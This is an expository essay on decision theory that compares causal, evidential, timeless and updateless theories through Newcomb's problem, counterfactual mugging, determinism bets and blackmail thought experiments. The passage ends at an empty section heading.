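The claim that the hour doesn't matter also assumes that Gloria's wants stay the same, because she uses her utility function to rank the decision-types. Suppose that between seven and eight she stops caring about any money beyond the first $1,000. Taking both boxes guarantees her that much, while taking only box B leaves her with nothing one time in ten, so at eight she takes both. A good Predictor would have foreseen this at seven and left box B empty.

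Her decision-type was "takes both boxes" at every moment, including before her values changed, when she still wanted the million. So the timelessness of a decision-type doesn't support the claim that a person's values stay fixed.

### Is the Predictor unfair?

People who take only box B like to ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they're so smart. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if someone predicts behavior well and pays a lot for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the millionaires are people the Predictor happens to favor.

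James Joyce gives the reply in more detail, in a dialogue between Rachel, who takes the thousand dollars, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel knows she is the type who takes the money and that the Predictor knew it too, so a thousand dollars was the most she was going to get, and it would have been silly to leave it behind. She admits she wishes she were like Irene, but this is a wish for the options Irene had, and she still thinks Irene should have taken the thousand.

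Yudkowsky grants that some problems are unfair and invents one as an example. In the Alphabetical Box, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. Choosing box A because you worked out that it will save her doesn't count. An agent able to rewrite her own code should make herself choose alphabetically on that occasion, but nobody would conclude that alphabetizing is a rational way to choose. The problem is unfair because the superintelligence rewards one way of thinking, whatever choice it leads to.

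The Predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what a player will choose, so it treats her the same whether she takes only box B after careful calculation, on a whim, or by alphabetical order. If it instead emptied box B for every follower of some theory, whatever she was going to choose, her poor results would not count against the theory, and everyone might as well take both boxes. Yudkowsky also notes that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes one box, not to have Irene's genes or philosophy.

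This answers the charge that the Predictor is prejudiced against rational people, but it doesn't fully answer Joyce. Rachel can agree that the Predictor looks only at choices and still insist that at eight her type is part of the background, like a gene. She can't change it, and the thousand dollars is on the table. Gloria thinks a person gets her type by choosing, so her type can't be part of the background while she is still choosing. The Alphabetical Box doesn't show which of them is right. Yudkowsky claims only that CDT isn't reflectively consistent, which Joyce accepts. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is irrational.

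Gibbard and Harper also tried to show that the "why aren't you rich" argument proves too much. In their variation, the player opens box B before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Nearly everyone who finds a million there leaves the thousand behind, saying that otherwise they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper find this absurd, since these players already know they have the million. Yudkowsky replies that anyone planning ahead would resolve to leave the thousand, and that a choice isn't necessarily foolish just because it looks foolish under the theory he is disputing.

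### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The same problem can arise without a Predictor. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 6 and the cooperator scores 0. A CDT agent defects, because defecting gains her one point whatever the other player does.

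Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of her, facing the same situation. A TDT agent reasons that if her computation outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and she scores 5, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and she scores 1. So she cooperates, and so does her copy.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "changing my policy". It can mean changing what one physical machine does, which leaves the twin's policy as it was, or changing what the shared source code compiles to, which changes the twin's policy too. They attribute the second reading to FDT, and TDT shares it.

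Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, in which every input is specified. Only a computation has a single fixed output. Strictly speaking, Andy and the simulated Andy run different computations if Andy's room has green walls and the simulated Andy's room has blue ones, even if their source code is identical. Yudkowsky still expects them to make the same choice, because the color of the walls has nothing to do with Andy's reasons.

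A Predictor might also take a shortcut, as the schoolboy Gauss did when he saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning, Yudkowsky treats the two as one node. If it only probably gives the same answer, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, which he calls somewhat ad hoc. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists related gaps, including computations that are uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about each other without exact simulation. TDT has no general rule for when two processes count as the same computation.

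An agent's choice can depend on the missing rule. Suppose a TDT agent thinks there is a chance s that the other player is running her computation, and that otherwise the other player's move has nothing to do with hers. If the computation is the same, cooperating raises her score from 1 to 5. If it isn't, cooperating lowers her score by 1. She should therefore cooperate if 4s > 1 − s, or s > 1/5. If the other player is an exact copy of her, s is 1, but TDT gives her no way to work out s for a stranger who has read the same books on decision theory.

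A person at twenty and the same person at fifty raise the same difficulty. On the strict definition, they run different computations if their beliefs or wants differ at all, and one's output doesn't fix the other's. On a looser definition, they might count as running the same computation, but only for choices where their differences matter as little as the color of Andy's walls.

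## Gardner's prime number: a decision that is fixed and still made

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor fills or empties box B an hour before the player chooses. Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* includes a version in which the prize depends on arithmetic, which nobody can change at any time. Most of the column consists of Nozick's comments on readers' letters, and Nozick credits this version to Newcomb. The Predictor puts a slip of paper with a whole number on it in box B. The slip is worth $1,000,000 if the number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and nothing otherwise. The Predictor writes a prime if it expects the player to take only box B, and a composite number, which has other factors, if it expects her to take both boxes. Box A still holds $1,000.

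Yudkowsky credits the puzzle to Gardner and tells it with an open box, so the player can read the number but can't test whether it is prime. Suppose the slip reads 104,729. To test it, she would have to divide it by each of the 66 primes up to 323. None divides it evenly, so the number is prime, and it will still be prime if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent therefore takes both, because her choice can't change whether the number is prime and box A adds $1,000 either way.

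Nozick replies on behalf of people who think a choice can affect the past. They needn't hold that a choice can make a number prime, only that it affects which number the Predictor wrote. A TDT agent can give the same reply without believing in backward causation. The output of her computation determines the forecast, which determines whether the Predictor looked for a prime or a composite number. Whether any particular number is prime still depends only on arithmetic.

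The open box makes the reply harder to use, because she can already see the number 104,729. When she supposes that she takes both boxes and that the Predictor doesn't make mistakes, she has to imagine either that the slip shows a different number from the one she sees or that 104,729 is not prime, which is mathematically false. Yudkowsky doesn't say which she should imagine.

### One real output and several imaginary ones

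Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime, and he adds that "nothing we do can possibly change our own decisions." A test for primes is a computation that always returns "prime" for 104,729. If we specify the player's beliefs, problem and procedure exactly, her decision is also the output of a fixed computation.

The player's thinking still produces her choice, even though that choice is fixed. The primality test returns "prime" only by going through the divisions, and a TDT agent chooses one box only by comparing that option with taking both. To compare them, she has to imagine taking both boxes, even though her procedure will never output that choice.

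Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the difficulty in symbols. Let f be the agent's decision procedure and x her problem, and suppose that f(x) = b. While deliberating, she asks what would happen if f(x) = c, which is as impossible as 7 + 5 = 13. Someone who looks back on a choice and wonders how the other option would have gone is asking the same question about f(x), so the puzzle also arises without predictors or planning ahead.

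Decision theories differ over how much of the world an agent should imagine changing along with its act. In Topper's comparison, an EDT agent imagines changing the most, a CDT agent the least, and an FDT agent an amount in between.

TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds, as Yudkowsky admits, but they can't see the contradiction while deciding, whereas a CDT agent can see it when he supposes that he and his simulation choose differently. A TDT agent isn't logically certain of her choice as long as she allows even a tiny chance that more thought will change it. She learns that the other worlds were never possible only after she chooses.

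### The egg at seven and at eight

Defenders of taking both boxes say the choice can't change what is in box B. Yudkowsky replies by asking what it would mean to change anything that hasn't happened yet.

An egg is whole at 7:00 and broken at 8:00. We say it changed because we count the egg at 7:00 and the egg at 8:00 as the same egg, in two different states. At 8:00 itself, the egg is in only one state. For someone to change the future in the same sense, tomorrow at 8:00 would have to be one way and then, later, another way, but there is no second time dimension in which that "later" could occur. The past can't change in this sense either. If you ate cereal this morning, it will always be true that you did, yet few people conclude that the choice wasn't yours.

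On Yudkowsky's account, when people talk of changing their future, they mean what he calls a future-in-isolation, which is what would happen to one part of the world if nothing outside it interfered. An egg rolling toward the edge of a table has a future-in-isolation in which it breaks. If someone catches it, it then has one in which it stays whole. In the same way, a lecturer predicts that she won't get tenure, works harder, and a year later predicts that she will. Her prediction changed, but the world as a whole, including her efforts, had one future all along.

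He similarly treats control as a relation between two parts of the world. A toy car in a deterministic world has only one future, but the child with the handset still controls it, because the car would have gone elsewhere if left alone.

Yudkowsky therefore proposes saying that decisions determine outcomes, rather than change them. If someone objects that the future is already determined, he replies that the agent determined it. This rebuts one argument for taking both boxes, that the agent should ignore what is in box B because they can't change it. The same reasoning would be an equally good reason to ignore the future.

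A defender of CDT can accept the new vocabulary, though, and keep her conclusion. She can say, without using the word "change", that her choice causes her bank balance tomorrow but doesn't cause anything in box B. To persuade her, a critic has to show that a choice can determine something without causing it. The essay *Can you control the past?* argues for this with two software twins who run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Whatever one twin writes on her whiteboard, the other writes on hers, even light-years away, and the essay describes this as a kind of control without causal contact.

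### Why determinism isn't fatalism

A fatalist thinks that an outcome will come about whatever anyone decides. Yudkowsky describes a world in which that would be true. An alien Author writes a novel and has living people act it out, with hidden machines to keep them to the plot. The Author has decreed a second world war. If Hitler declines to start it, the machines alter his mind or give another German dreams of grandeur, so the war starts on schedule however much the players deliberate.

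Our world has no such machinery, as far as anyone knows. If it is deterministic, only one course of events is possible, but it comes about through what people decide. In the prime-number game, a TDT agent wins the million because her reasoning leads her to take one box. If it had led her to take both, the Predictor would have written a composite number. In the Author's version, the number on the slip would be prime whatever her reasoning led her to do.

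Yudkowsky argues that people slide from determinism into fatalism because they picture the agent as standing outside nature. On that picture, if physics fixes every act, nothing seems left for the person to do. But a person is made of physics, much as an airplane is made of atoms, and drag slows the airplane even though it appears in no fundamental law.

He also blames a misleading image of time. Physicists describe history as a single four-dimensional block, and people picture this as a painting. Adding a dab of paint to the *Mona Lisa* doesn't change the rest of the canvas, so they suppose that a different choice wouldn't change the rest of history. By that reasoning, the Allies would still have won World War II if a black hole had swallowed the solar system in 1933.

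Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner to try to resolve the problem, 89 would take only box B, 37 would take both, and 13 thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent. Some readers had the same worry in another form, arguing that if anyone can predict our decisions, we have no free will and so make no real choices. Isaac Asimov, who called himself a determinist, would have taken both boxes as a vote for free will. He expected to find box B empty, and said that anyone who took it alone had shown a willingness to be a slave. But if both choices are outputs of a computation, someone who takes only box B is no less free than someone who takes both.

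In the column, Nozick himself suggests that we might mind less that our acts have causes if one of the causes is that the act was the better one, just as nobody minds that a magazine on the table causes our belief that it is there. A belief without some such cause would hardly count as knowledge. He concedes that this reasoning is hard to apply to wrong acts, which raise the pressing questions about responsibility.

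### Four arguments for the timeless way of imagining

Nobody can observe what an unchosen act would have led to, so Yudkowsky needs other grounds for preferring his way of imagining those consequences. He gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

One claim is that a TDT agent who tries the other act once, out of curiosity, gets the result she predicted, while other agents are surprised. His example for EDT is a variant of the smoking lesion in which a gene causes both throat abscesses and a fondness for chewing gum, while the gum itself slightly protects against abscesses. An EDT agent without the gene avoids gum because people who chew it get more abscesses. If abscesses were minor and temporary, with a new risk each day, she could chew gum for a few months and discover that her own rate stayed low.

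It is harder to catch a CDT agent in a mistake. Once he knows he is about to take one box, he revises his estimate of what the Predictor did. He now expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both, and the million is there. His own plan is relevant evidence, and a good forecaster would use it, though Yudkowsky objects that we don't let physicists switch predictions when we announce an unusual experiment.

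The test also changes what it is meant to measure. An agent who takes both boxes to see what happens wants something she doesn't want on an ordinary round. Her trial shows what a curious agent's computation returns and earns, but not what would have followed if her ordinary computation, with its ordinary inputs, had returned "both boxes". This argument can establish at most that a TDT agent's predictions don't change when she acts out of character.

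His better point is that a TDT agent sees no contradiction in the worlds she imagines, but this holds only if she can't prove in advance what she will do.

Yudkowsky also values using one diagram for everybody. A TDT agent describes herself as she would describe any other player, whereas a CDT agent makes an exception of himself when he decides. But TDT agents don't entirely avoid making an exception. Yudkowsky points out that intervening on a diagram presupposes somebody outside it, and that a diagram of the whole universe would leave nobody to intervene. A TDT agent intervenes at a better place than a CDT agent does, but she still sets the output of her computation directly, which cuts it off from the beliefs and wants that produce it.

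The last of the four arguments is that people who imagine unchosen acts in the timeless way win the million. Topper likewise suggests setting metaphysics aside and adopting whichever theory earns the most. This argument probably persuades the most people, but it can't persuade someone who thinks, as Joyce does, that the Predictor gave those winners better options.

### Bets on the past

Philosophers who have never taken up TDT have debated a closely related problem. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that the classic form of CDT tells an agent to choose an act that would have a good outcome if she chose it. On the standard account of such "if" statements, when the laws of nature are deterministic, anything different in the present would require either a different distant past or a breach of the laws. For example, if you had blinked a moment ago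 when in fact you didn't, either the Big Bang would have gone differently or a law of physics would have failed, and neither answer is attractive. CDT agents usually imagine the past as it was, with a small local miracle just before the act.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses one in which the agent is certain determinism is true. She can raise her arm or not, and the payoffs depend on what the laws of nature and the state of the universe at noon yesterday make inevitable.

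| | Yesterday made it inevitable that she keeps her arm down | Yesterday made it inevitable that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, that was already inevitable yesterday, and she loses a dollar. If she keeps it down, she wins a dollar. The other two cells can't occur. A CDT agent, who can't affect yesterday, gives the left-hand column the same probability p whatever she does. Raising her arm then has an expected value of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. She therefore raises it for a supposed advantage of $9, and is certain to lose $1. Kment compares this to betting that you aren't making that very bet.

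A TDT agent would presumably keep her arm down. The action that was already inevitable yesterday is the one her computation outputs, so she can't consistently treat one as variable and the other as fixed.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that patching CDT won't help as long as the agent still values each act by its expected utility on the supposition that she does it. EDT, the usual versions of CDT, and TDT as its formula is written all have this form. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. She faces one of two bets.

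- She cares only about being right, and raises her hand to assert D or keeps it down to deny D. It seems obvious that she should raise it.
- Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. She can't affect 1900, so by the reasoning that favors taking both boxes she should keep it down.

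No theory of this form can deliver both verdicts. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. Call the probability of both a, and the probability that H is true and D false b. On the supposition that she keeps her hand down, D can be true only if H is false. Call the probability that H is true (and so D false) d, and the probability that both are false f. The verdict on asserting D requires

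a > d + f.

The verdict on the prizes requires M(a + b) < Md + T, however small T is beside M, and therefore

a + b ≤ d.

But then a is no greater than d, which contradicts the previous line, since none of these numbers can be negative. EDT agents avoid this problem by raising their hands for the large prize, and a TDT agent can do the same. The problem remains only for someone who wants to keep taking both boxes.

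A CDT agent can try to avoid the problem by denying that she faces a decision at all. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, reports Joyce's view that the agent may ignore the case in which D is true, because one of her options is then impossible, though she doesn't know which. Yudkowsky accepts this description but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks deciding always involves impossible options that the agent can't yet identify.

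Fusco objects that Elga holds the agent's probabilities constant across the two bets. An agent who leans toward an act becomes more confident that anyone who predicted her choice predicted that act, and the prizes affect which way she leans. In one problem, a good predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if the predictor expects the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if the predictor expects her to take the free bus. If she starts out 75% confident of staying, staying is worth $7.50 and the bus $3.75, so a CDT agent may stay, growing more confident of staying as she does. In a second problem, she has $20 in the bank if the predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. With the same starting beliefs, she takes the bus. Her probabilities therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts, even though they were the same when she heard about each one.

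This answers Elga's proof, at least when the two bets come separately. If they come together, Fusco treats them as a new problem with new payoffs. It doesn't help the CDT agent with Ahmed's bet on her arm, where raising her arm comes out $9 ahead at every level of confidence. In a remark that Yudkowsky could have written, Fusco says that even if one of her options is impossible, "I can choose which option I (justifiedly!) believe it is."

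Kment gives up more of CDT. He tells the agent to hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, and to assess each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. She should therefore weight EDT's reasoning by her confidence that such facts determine her act, and CDT's by her confidence that they don't. In Ahmed's bet she keeps her arm down. So for Kment, her belief about determinism matters to her choice. It doesn't for Yudkowsky, who says that a decision determines its outcome whether or not the decision is deterministic.

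In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson try to keep CDT for agents who take determinism seriously. According to Elga, they exclude from the calculation any combination of act and circumstance that conflicts with the laws of nature. A reply, *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022), questions whether an agent who follows this advice will always take both boxes. Two-boxing was much of the reason for wanting to keep CDT.

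### If the computation had returned something else

These philosophers disagree about whether an agent who imagines acting otherwise should suppose that the past was different or that the laws of nature were. A TDT agent has to suppose that a logical truth is false, and there is no accepted theory of what else would then be different.

Ordinary logic doesn't help, because a false mathematical premise implies anything. If her computation returns "one box", then "if it returned 'both boxes', I would get a trillion dollars" counts as true, and so does "if it returned 'both boxes', I would get nothing". Arithmetic also has no equivalent of the small miracle. If 7 divided 104,729, it would also have to divide 2, because it divides 104,727, and that would change every sum that involves a 2 or a 7.

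TDT uses a diagram in place of a theory of what depends on an agent's output. To consider a different output, the agent changes whatever the arrows lead to from it and holds everything else fixed. This works well for exact copies of her, because it is obvious which arrows to draw. In harder cases, whoever draws the diagram must already know what depends on her output, which is the problem a theory would need to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares still had no general solution in 2017.

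Yudkowsky's fallback is that, since nobody can check these imagined worlds, an agent may as well choose a rule for imagining them that leads to good outcomes. Topper follows this through by having FDT, CDT and EDT agents compete in a simulated evolutionary environment, and reports that FDT does well. Such a contest can rank procedures by their results, but an agent facing a new problem, with no results yet, can't use it to work out which other facts to vary along with her choice. CDT agents in a deterministic world also have trouble with this, as Ahmed's bets show, but they at least have a method for everyday cases.

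The prime number also illustrates a simpler point, which this uncertainty doesn't affect. A test for primes will return "prime" for 104,729 in any year, and "composite" for 104,731, which is 11 × 9,521. Likewise, a decision procedure always gives the same answer for the same beliefs, wants and options, but may give a different answer if any of them changes. A person sealed off from everything else would have a single future-in-isolation for life. Actual people are more like the egg, because outside forces act on them every day. Arithmetic has no bearing on whether those forces change what they want.

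## Counterfactual mugging: a policy fixed before the evidence

A player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether box B is full, so she can still hope to win the million. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the player knows before she chooses that she can't win anything. Omega, a predictor who never lies, tells her that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails.

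She will never meet Omega again. She also hears of the game only after the toss, so she could not have bound herself beforehand, for instance by agreeing to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a player might pay for the sake of another version of herself who saw heads. To remove this reason for paying, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch.

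Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The player wants money just as much as she did before the toss, and she has learned only how the coin fell.

### Why a TDT agent keeps her $100

As in Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent who supposes that her output is "pay" also supposes that Omega predicts that she will pay. But that prediction earns her money only if the coin landed heads, and she has updated on seeing tails, lowering her probability of heads to 0. Paying is therefore worth 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100, so she refuses.

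In July 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that TDT gave reflectively consistent answers to three problems like Newcomb's, but that he had no general theory under which an agent pays Omega. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as undefined rather than a refusal. The agent would pay if the heads world were added to her diagram and the money she would win there were counted, but TDT's procedure doesn't include these steps.

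An agent's answer also depends on when Omega asks. LessWrong describes Omega scanning the agent to make a copy for its prediction, and works out what CDT and EDT agents would agree to at each stage. The TDT column follows from TDT's formula.

| When the agent must decide | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before she sees the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
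| After she sees tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

After Omega scans her, a CDT agent thinks she can no longer influence the copy. EDT and TDT agents still connect their choice with Omega's forecast, and they change their answer only when they see how the coin landed. All three are dynamically inconsistent here, even though their preferences stay the same.

They could still pay if they suspect that they are the simulated copy. Suppose an agent who hears Omega's request thinks she is equally likely to be a real person who saw tails or a simulation that Omega is running because the real coin landed heads. If she cares about the real person's money, paying has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, so the expected gain is again $4,950. The theories therefore give different answers to Nesov's problem only for agents who are sure they aren't in the simulation.

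### Choosing an output for every starting world

Dai's agent pays at all three stages. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he treats the world as a program that at some point runs the agent's own program, S. The agent doesn't know which program the real world is, so Dai gives S a list of candidates. In the simplest case, S also has a starting probability for each candidate and a utility function that rates how each one runs.

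When S receives an observation X, it computes, for each possible output Y, how every program on the list would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Y can affect even a world program that never runs S, if that program contains another algorithm that always gives the same answers as S.

S never excludes a world because of what it observes. Many worlds still don't affect the comparison, because S never receives the input X in them and nothing in them depends on how S would respond to X. S never receives the input "tails" in the heads world either, but Omega's forecast in that world depends on what S would return for "tails", so the heads world still counts.

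Dai writes the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With the sides of the coin as Nesov has them, the final balances are:

| Output on "tails" | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep it | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The expected difference between paying and refusing is the same $4,950. Paying can still be better if Omega is an imperfect predictor. It costs $50 on average, since the agent is asked for $100 only half the time, and each percentage point added to the probability that Omega predicts payment is worth $50. So the agent should pay if returning "give $100" raises that probability by more than one percentage point.

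An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, despite the name, as one of Dai's examples shows. Balls are drawn one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and she scores more for better forecasts. Her best forecast is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so she says 5/10 at first and 4/9 after seeing one red ball. She has chosen a response to each possible history of draws, and in this case the best responses are the same as those of an agent who updates.

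A UDT agent's bets don't always match the probabilities it would reach by updating. Yudkowsky said Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems, but he also found the implications startling. In his example, you wake in a red room if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and an astronomical number wake in green ones. On one common way of updating, waking in a red room makes tails almost certain, because on heads you would very probably have woken in a green one. A UDT agent in a red room bets as if tails had a probability of one half, because exactly one copy places the bet whichever way the coin lands.

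### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's original procedure, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best output for the input it has received. In 2010 he found a case where it fails. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 will do if she chooses A. If she assumes that copy 2 will do the same, either letter earns her nothing. If she assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, either letter earns her $10, so she may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both earn nothing.

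Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the one listed first. Each copy then takes the action that the policy assigns to her number. UDT 1.0 could also have earned the money if its beliefs about the other copy had happened to fit together correctly, but its procedure does nothing to make them fit.

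An example on LessWrong has only one agent, who sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. She gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have chosen differently after the other result. A UDT 1.0 agent who expects she would have taken $10 after the other result will take $10 now. A UDT 1.1 agent always takes $20.

McAllister (2011) writes out both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a complete history of all the candidate worlds, and let M be the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E.

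UDT 1.0, on input X, picks the output Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

UDT 1.1 picks the policy f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), and then returns f(X).

The second sum contains no X. McAllister points out that an agent who has found the best policy and remembers it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

### What stays fixed

Like Fallenstein's genie, a UDT 1.1 agent keeps one policy permanently. Her starting probabilities and utility function determine that policy, given her options and her way of working out what each policy leads to. Chris_Leong (2018), in a comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, expresses this by saying that the set of possible worlds remains the same in UDT.

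A TDT agent's output is fixed only for a given state of belief, so she would agree to pay Omega if asked a minute before seeing the coin but refuse if asked a minute after. A UDT agent's beliefs, in the everyday sense, also change after the toss, but when she compared policies she already decided what to do if she saw tails.

Two UDT agents can give Omega different answers because they started with different beliefs or because they want different things. If an agent's starting probability of heads is h, paying is worth $10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h), which is positive only if h is above 1/101. An agent who started out almost certain of tails would therefore refuse. An agent who gave heads and tails equal odds would also refuse if losing her last $100 mattered more to her than gaining $10,000.

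This is as close as any of these theories comes to the idea that a person chooses once. But UDT requires a constant utility function and doesn't explain why anyone would have one. Dai has noted that a UDT agent may value some of her copies more than others, as long as the weights she gives them never change and don't depend on what she observes. An agent whose wants change over time doesn't meet that condition, and facing Omega's coin toss wouldn't make her wants constant.

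People also don't have a policy worked out in advance. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a more human version, in which you make one "great commitment" to do whatever you would have committed to beforehand. Someone who makes that commitment at thirty has to figure out, case by case, what she would have wanted, and decide whether to go by what she wanted at thirty or at some earlier age.

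### Blackmail and the case for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for choosing policies, using a story in which an agent whose policy is to refuse to pay loses nothing. A rich AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly builds a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system sends him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

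If the system follows CDT, it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system with a policy of refusing never sees the virus and loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem counterfactual blackmail. As with Omega, a CDT agent who could choose a policy beforehand would choose the one she later abandons.

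Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he always blackmails systems that would pay, and has a probability e of mistakenly blackmailing a system that would refuse. Paying loses $100 million and refusing loses e × $150 million on average, so refusing is better if e is below two-thirds.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that an agent who chooses among policies does better than one who conditions on her observations first, whenever the two methods recommend different acts. The first agent can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, while the second can't always imitate the best policy.

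That is correct if "better" means better on average by the agent's starting probabilities. A critic who asks what the agent should do given everything she now knows is using a different standard, which the argument doesn't show to be wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's advice to make much the same kind of refusal in a blackmail case "insane". Policies are also easier to defend in blackmail than in Nesov's case, because an agent who would refuse a perfect predictor never has to carry out her refusal, while half of those who would pay Omega lose $100.

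Choosing policies isn't enough. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher copies the system's original code before the system can rewrite itself. A CDT system thinks it can no longer affect his forecast, so it expects that a patch making it refuse to pay would turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million one. It might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch. Even a version of CDT that compares policies would give in. UDT refuses because, like TDT, it treats its choice as also determining the copy's output.

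### Paying for a world that didn't happen

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can say that the $4,950 was an average over two worlds, one of which turned out not to exist. She is in the other, where paying would leave her $100 poorer. One-boxers often say that rational agents should win, and according to LessWrong, Nesov observed that this slogan could be a reason to keep the money.

One commenter on Nesov's post answered by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells her that it would have handed over $10,000, but it simulated the other result and saw her refuse to pay. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. This is Yudkowsky's argument about decision-types again, but Rachel's answer is harder to rebut here, because a player who has seen tails knows that being the right sort of person earned her nothing, while Rachel didn't know what was in box B.

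Another reader offered a more everyday version of the case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would think they owed Bob $100. But Bob is a friend whose favors you may want again, and he would presumably have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would repay him. People may therefore pay Bob for reasons that don't apply to Omega.

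A stronger argument comes from a symmetrical version of the game, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who never pay gain nothing, so caring about what you would have done in the other world makes you richer in the real one. A TDT agent might collect the money too, by treating "asked after heads" and "asked after tails" as one computation, though this is harder to justify if Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. But the symmetrical game doesn't settle whether to pay in Nesov's game, where a player who pays on tails gets nothing back in the world she lives in.

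A defender of UDT can also deny that the agent cares about unreal worlds. On another reading of the same mathematics, the agent cares only about whether her act scores highest on a certain fixed function. She is then like someone who keeps a promise because it is a promise, whatever the consequences. This reading makes her easier to understand, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt her function.

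### Where the even odds come from

The sum of $4,950 assumes a 50% chance of heads, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where that probability comes from. The player had never thought about this coin until Omega told her, in the same conversation, that it was fair and that it had landed tails. She is supposed to use the first fact but not the second when she values her policy.

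A UDT agent can answer that she relies on neither. Her starting probabilities cover worlds in which an honest Omega reports heads and worlds in which it reports tails, and she gives the two kinds equal weight if she has no reason to think one more likely. This answer requires her to have starting probabilities for situations she has never imagined.

A commenter under Nesov's post showed how much depends on them by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. No-mega asks for nothing and simply looks at what you would have done. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. Then

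paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950,

refusing Omega is worth p × $10,000,

and paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but a UDT agent can't, because she keeps No-mega's worlds in the sum. Other commenters replied that for every No-mega one can imagine another being who rewards people for paying, so these beings cancel out and only Omega affects the decision. This may be right, but it is a claim about the starting probabilities, which UDT has no rule for setting.

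### Ignorance about arithmetic

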